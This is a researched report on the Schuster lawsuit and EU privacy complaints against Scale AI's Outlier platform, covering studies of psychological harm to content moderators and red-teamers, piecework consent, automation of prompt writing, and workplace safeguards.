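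According to the French complaint, an analytics tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and contacted its servers every few seconds. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several other companies (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). A network recording is better evidence than a worker's recollection, but it can't show whether the worker agreed to the tracking.

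Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said contributors opt into and switch on a separate tool that records time and screen activity on some projects. McKinney alleged that contractors had to install such a tool. The parties disagree about whether workers had a real choice, as they do over the disturbing prompts.

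The regulators have not ruled, and noyb gave no date for a decision. None of the five complaints concerns psychological harm, but the grievance about unanswered requests could matter to people who say the work injured them. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for an Outlier worker could include records of which tasks they did and for how long. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives state residents a similar right against large businesses, and since 2023 it has fully covered employees and independent contractors. Any *Schuster* plaintiff who lives in California could therefore ask Scale for some of these records without waiting for discovery.

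## Research on the harm and the debate over its cost, to 2026

Records of tasks and hours could show what each plaintiff worked on, but not whether such work makes people ill. Most of the evidence on that question comes from research on content moderators, because psychologists began studying them before they studied people who write prompts for chatbots.

### Content moderators

A moderator can develop PTSD without being present at a traumatic event. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual counts repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events, even through a screen, if the exposure is part of the person's job. It is less clear whether an invented scene counts, because the manual refers to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and a scenario that a tasker made up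 for a chatbot never happened. Scale's experts could use this to dispute a diagnosis of PTSD, but not one of depression or anxiety, neither of which requires a traumatic event.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a ten-question scale, 24 percent reported moderate to severe distress, compared with 17 percent of students in an earlier study by other researchers. A previous online survey of moderators found a rate of 35 percent, but its response rate is unknown, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer. The newer survey is less prone to this bias because about four in five moderators responded.

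Moderators who were exposed to distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point scale than those exposed weekly or monthly. Those exposed less than monthly did no better than the weekly and monthly group. This is consistent with the material causing the harm, but a survey at a single point in time can't prove it.

Questionnaires can also overstate illness. Gauthier's team gave one to 166 moderators, recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 26 percent scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. The team then studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing content. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the same cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of them. The interviewers still found more symptoms in the moderators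 than in the comparison group. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though that figure is very imprecise because the groups were so small. A *Schuster* plaintiff would therefore be better off relying on a clinician's interview than on a questionnaire, and may find depression easier to prove than PTSD.

The highest figures come from a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi, whose lawyers filed medical reports in December 2024 by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. The moderators had worked for Sama, which also supplied OpenAI's Kenyan labellers. Kanyanya assessed 144 volunteers from among the 185 claimants and classed 81 percent as having severe PTSD, according to Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. Even if none of the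 other 41 had severe PTSD, about 63 percent of all the claimants would. But people who join a lawsuit over trauma are more likely to have it, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general.

Kanyanya also said in an affidavit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that many of the moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating. This suggests that the distress can outlast the work, although losing their jobs may also have contributed, since Sama had laid off all 260 moderators at the Nairobi hub in 2023. Meta declined to comment on the reports.

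Few researchers have followed content moderators over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them resilience training during paid hours. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering, barely changed, from 21.1 in the first three months to 21.2 after about a year. The scale runs from 10 to 50, and scores up to 22 are considered low.

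That is less reassuring because only 131 of the 311 supplied a third measurement, and those 131 had started lower, at 20.2. Their average rose by about a point, which could be chance. Nobody knows how the other 180 were doing by then; some may have quit and others may have skipped the survey. The study also had no comparison group, and all its authors work for TaskUs.

Much of this research concerns images and video, but it has some bearing on text. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 77 percent of the moderators reported seeing hate speech, much of it presumably written, though none of these moderators had to write it themselves.

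### People who train and test AI models

Research on AI data workers covers their working conditions more than their health. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. Scale AI was among the four most common employers. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, 22 percent had access to teletherapy, and 1 percent had a time limit on sensitive work. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the figures cover 28 companies rather than Outlier alone.

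The survey didn't measure symptoms, but some workers described them. One with complex PTSD said that sensitive tasks made it worse and that they could lose the job for complaining. A smaller survey by the labour rights group Equidem, cited by Brookings, recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. Neither survey gives a rate of illness. AlgorithmWatch's interviews with workers for Outlier and its competitors contain almost nothing about psychological injury.

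*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the evidence of strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labelling. There is little direct evidence about people who rank ordinary chatbot answers. Interviewers diagnosed PTSD in none of the 26 labellers and support workers in Gauthier's Seattle sample. This supports limiting any class in *Schuster* to people who worked on violent or abusive material, instead of including every Outlier contractor.

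Writing disturbing material may harm workers in ways that viewing it doesn't. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming "interactional labor" because the worker plays a malicious person and helps create the harmful scene. They compare it with the work of soldiers and actors, who also take an active part in something distressing. US veterans who killed in war have more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence they saw. Some actors have nightmares about their characters' traumas or start to mistake a character's thoughts for their own.

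Pendse's team cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to answer the objection that red-teamers type at a machine, whereas soldiers kill people. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, the condition closest to Outlier work. A brief stress response is also far less serious than a psychiatric disorder, so the experiment makes the alleged harm more plausible without showing that it is common.

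Imagining disturbing scenes may also cause harm. Among the trauma-exposed moderators in Gauthier's international sample, those who habitually thought in mental images had worse PTSD symptoms. Prompt writers have to picture the scenes they describe and can't try to avoid it, as a moderator can when viewing disturbing material.

Few studies have directly measured psychological harm to red-teamers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 South Korean graduates of regional universities before and after they spent 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult that group. Their distress and negative mood rose sharply. Their opinion of themselves as individuals didn't change significantly, but their regard for their group fell. Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, and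 one of them described a pounding heart.

Yet 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time, and some felt they were protecting others from biased AI. None later reported lasting distress. The experiment lacked a control group, and insults about one's own background may hurt more than a stranger's scenario. Spending an afternoon on child abuse scenarios could easily be worse than spending 45 minutes on snobbery, though. Among experienced red-teamers, those who took part in an early Anthropic project felt positively about their tasks, while others have told researchers about guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, according to Pendse's review. The harm alleged in *Schuster* is therefore plausible, but there is no good estimate of how many prompt writers develop it.

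### Necessity, consent and piecework

One argument for this work is the number of people it can protect. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of them suicidal or planning to hurt somebody, and examples from a few thousand workers can influence how it answers all of them. Society already accepts dangerous jobs such as firefighting if workers know the risks and get decent pay, training and equipment. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI's description of its external red-teaming lists similar conditions: informed consent, fair compensation and mental health resources.

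This argument justifies the work but not poor working conditions. Leaving the people who write training examples without a counsellor doesn't make a suicidal teenager safer, and it may make the teenager less safe if strain worsens the workers' judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises that possibility but doesn't establish it.

Informed consent is also hard to get because prompt writers can't look up their chance of developing PTSD the way firefighters can look up injury rates. Even an honest company can only describe the material, say that the risk is uncertain, and let people leave if the work affects them badly.

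Critics of piecework doubt that workers are free to leave disturbing tasks. Seventy percent of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A worker at Telus, another AI contractor, feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. On Outlier, some people stay up all night to catch new tasks, and one contractor in Germany got work only once a week, according to AlgorithmWatch. A contractor with so little work might lose a week's income by declining a disturbing task.

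A former Outlier worker described an even harsher rule to the union's researchers. On one project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A worker who stopped after 90 minutes without succeeding would lose 90 minutes' pay, or $30 at $20 an hour. In Kim's experiment, the participants who found the task most frustrating tended to have the largest increases in negative mood, and losing two hours' pay would presumably be more frustrating than anything in that experiment.

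Some pieceworkers can still give meaningful consent, however. More than half of the surveyed data workers had at least one other job, and a person with a decent second income can give up $30 to escape a horrible conversation. The problem is mostly the pay rules, which a company can change while still paying by the task. If someone leaves a task, it could pay for the minutes already worked and offer a different task at the same rate.

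### How much of the work can models do?

If models can do most of this work, companies have less reason to expose people to it. Models can write hostile prompts, answer them and grade the answers. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model revises its own harmful answers, and a model rather than a person picks the less harmful of two replies. A model also wrote most of the hostile prompts, though only after people had written tens of thousands. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share of prompts that needs a human author has presumably fallen.

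This weakens the argument from necessity and could help the plaintiffs. If a model could have written the abuser's lines, a company needs a good reason for having asked a person to write them. The strength of Scale's reason depends on what models could do before 2025, when the plaintiffs were working.

People still have to check machine labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and machine labelling of hate speech in TikTok comments, partly to spare people from reading it. The models labelled too many comments as hateful, and many of their confident mistakes involved comments that criticised immigration policy. A company that saved money by sending people only the cases where the model was unsure would miss these mistakes, so people also have to read a sample of the confident decisions.

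Synthetic training data also needs people to validate and refine it, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, GIZ. People may notice a new kind of harm before anyone has written a rule against it. One of Kim's participants, a private tutor, based an attack on what colleagues had said about parents who wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. A model could generate a similar scene, but a developer would first have to know to test for this prejudice.

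These replies justify keeping some people involved, but not as many as before. If people check one item in twenty, they read 5,000 items from a set of 100,000. They would also be reading the scenes rather than writing them, which should help if the particular damage comes from playing the abuser.

The work that remains after automation could be worse for each person who does it. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as companies automate routine labelling, people get more of the complex and sensitive material. A small team that reads the worst 5,000 items all day, every day, would resemble the most distressed group in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Spreading those items among more people, each working on them once a week, might do less harm.

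### Which safeguards work?

Researchers have tested changes to images more rigorously than most other safeguards, with disappointing results. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to judge mostly disturbing images in colour, in greyscale or with a blur. The changes made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or intrusive memories. In a second experiment with 365 people, anxiety rose by a similar amount in those who chose a modified format and those who didn't. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why the blur didn't help.

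Most participants weren't moderators, and the procedure took about 35 minutes, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over months of work. In an earlier trial with working moderators, greyscale improved positive mood but left negative mood unchanged. Neither visual change helps people who write text.

The evidence for counselling is a little better. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Distressed moderators may be more likely to seek help, which would make a useful service look less effective than it is. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so contractors may be reluctant to talk to counsellors provided by a platform that removes people from projects without explanation.

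Limits on exposure have only indirect support. Daily exposure was associated with greater distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey, but the number of hours a day didn't predict the severity of symptoms in Gauthier's international sample. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on detecting toxic memes, limited its labellers to 50 memes a day and held a 15-minute wellbeing session each day. It adopted these measures as precautions and didn't test them experimentally, so they don't show whether 50 is the right number. Outlier could easily enforce a limit, since the platform already times its tasks.

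Specific warnings cost little, and researchers have begun designing them with crowdworkers, as in *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). Crowdworkers often have no human resources department or company counsellor to turn to if a warning is inadequate. A warning mainly helps people who can act on it, so it makes sense to combine it with a penalty-free opt-out.

Kim's team described the offensive content when recruiting, excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and promised full pay to anyone who left. One of the 20 participants stopped ten minutes early, a loss of about 1 percent of the group's total time. A company would have to guard against people who accept tasks just to quit and collect the pay, but honest use of the opt-out might cost it very little. Distress still rose during the experiment, and because every participant had the same protections, the results can't show how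 much distress those protections prevented.

Pendse's team suggest that red-teamers who play abusers borrow a technique from actors. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that separates them from the character, and they discuss with colleagues how the part made them feel. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for the work and meet other red-teamers afterwards. The researchers haven't tested this on red-teamers.

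Gauthier's findings give some reason to try having freelancers talk about their work. Among trauma-exposed moderators, those who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse PTSD symptoms. Talking may help, or people with severe symptoms may avoid the subject. Outlier could make talking easier at almost no cost by stating in its non-disclosure agreement that freelancers may tell a friend or a therapist what a task was about and how it affected them.
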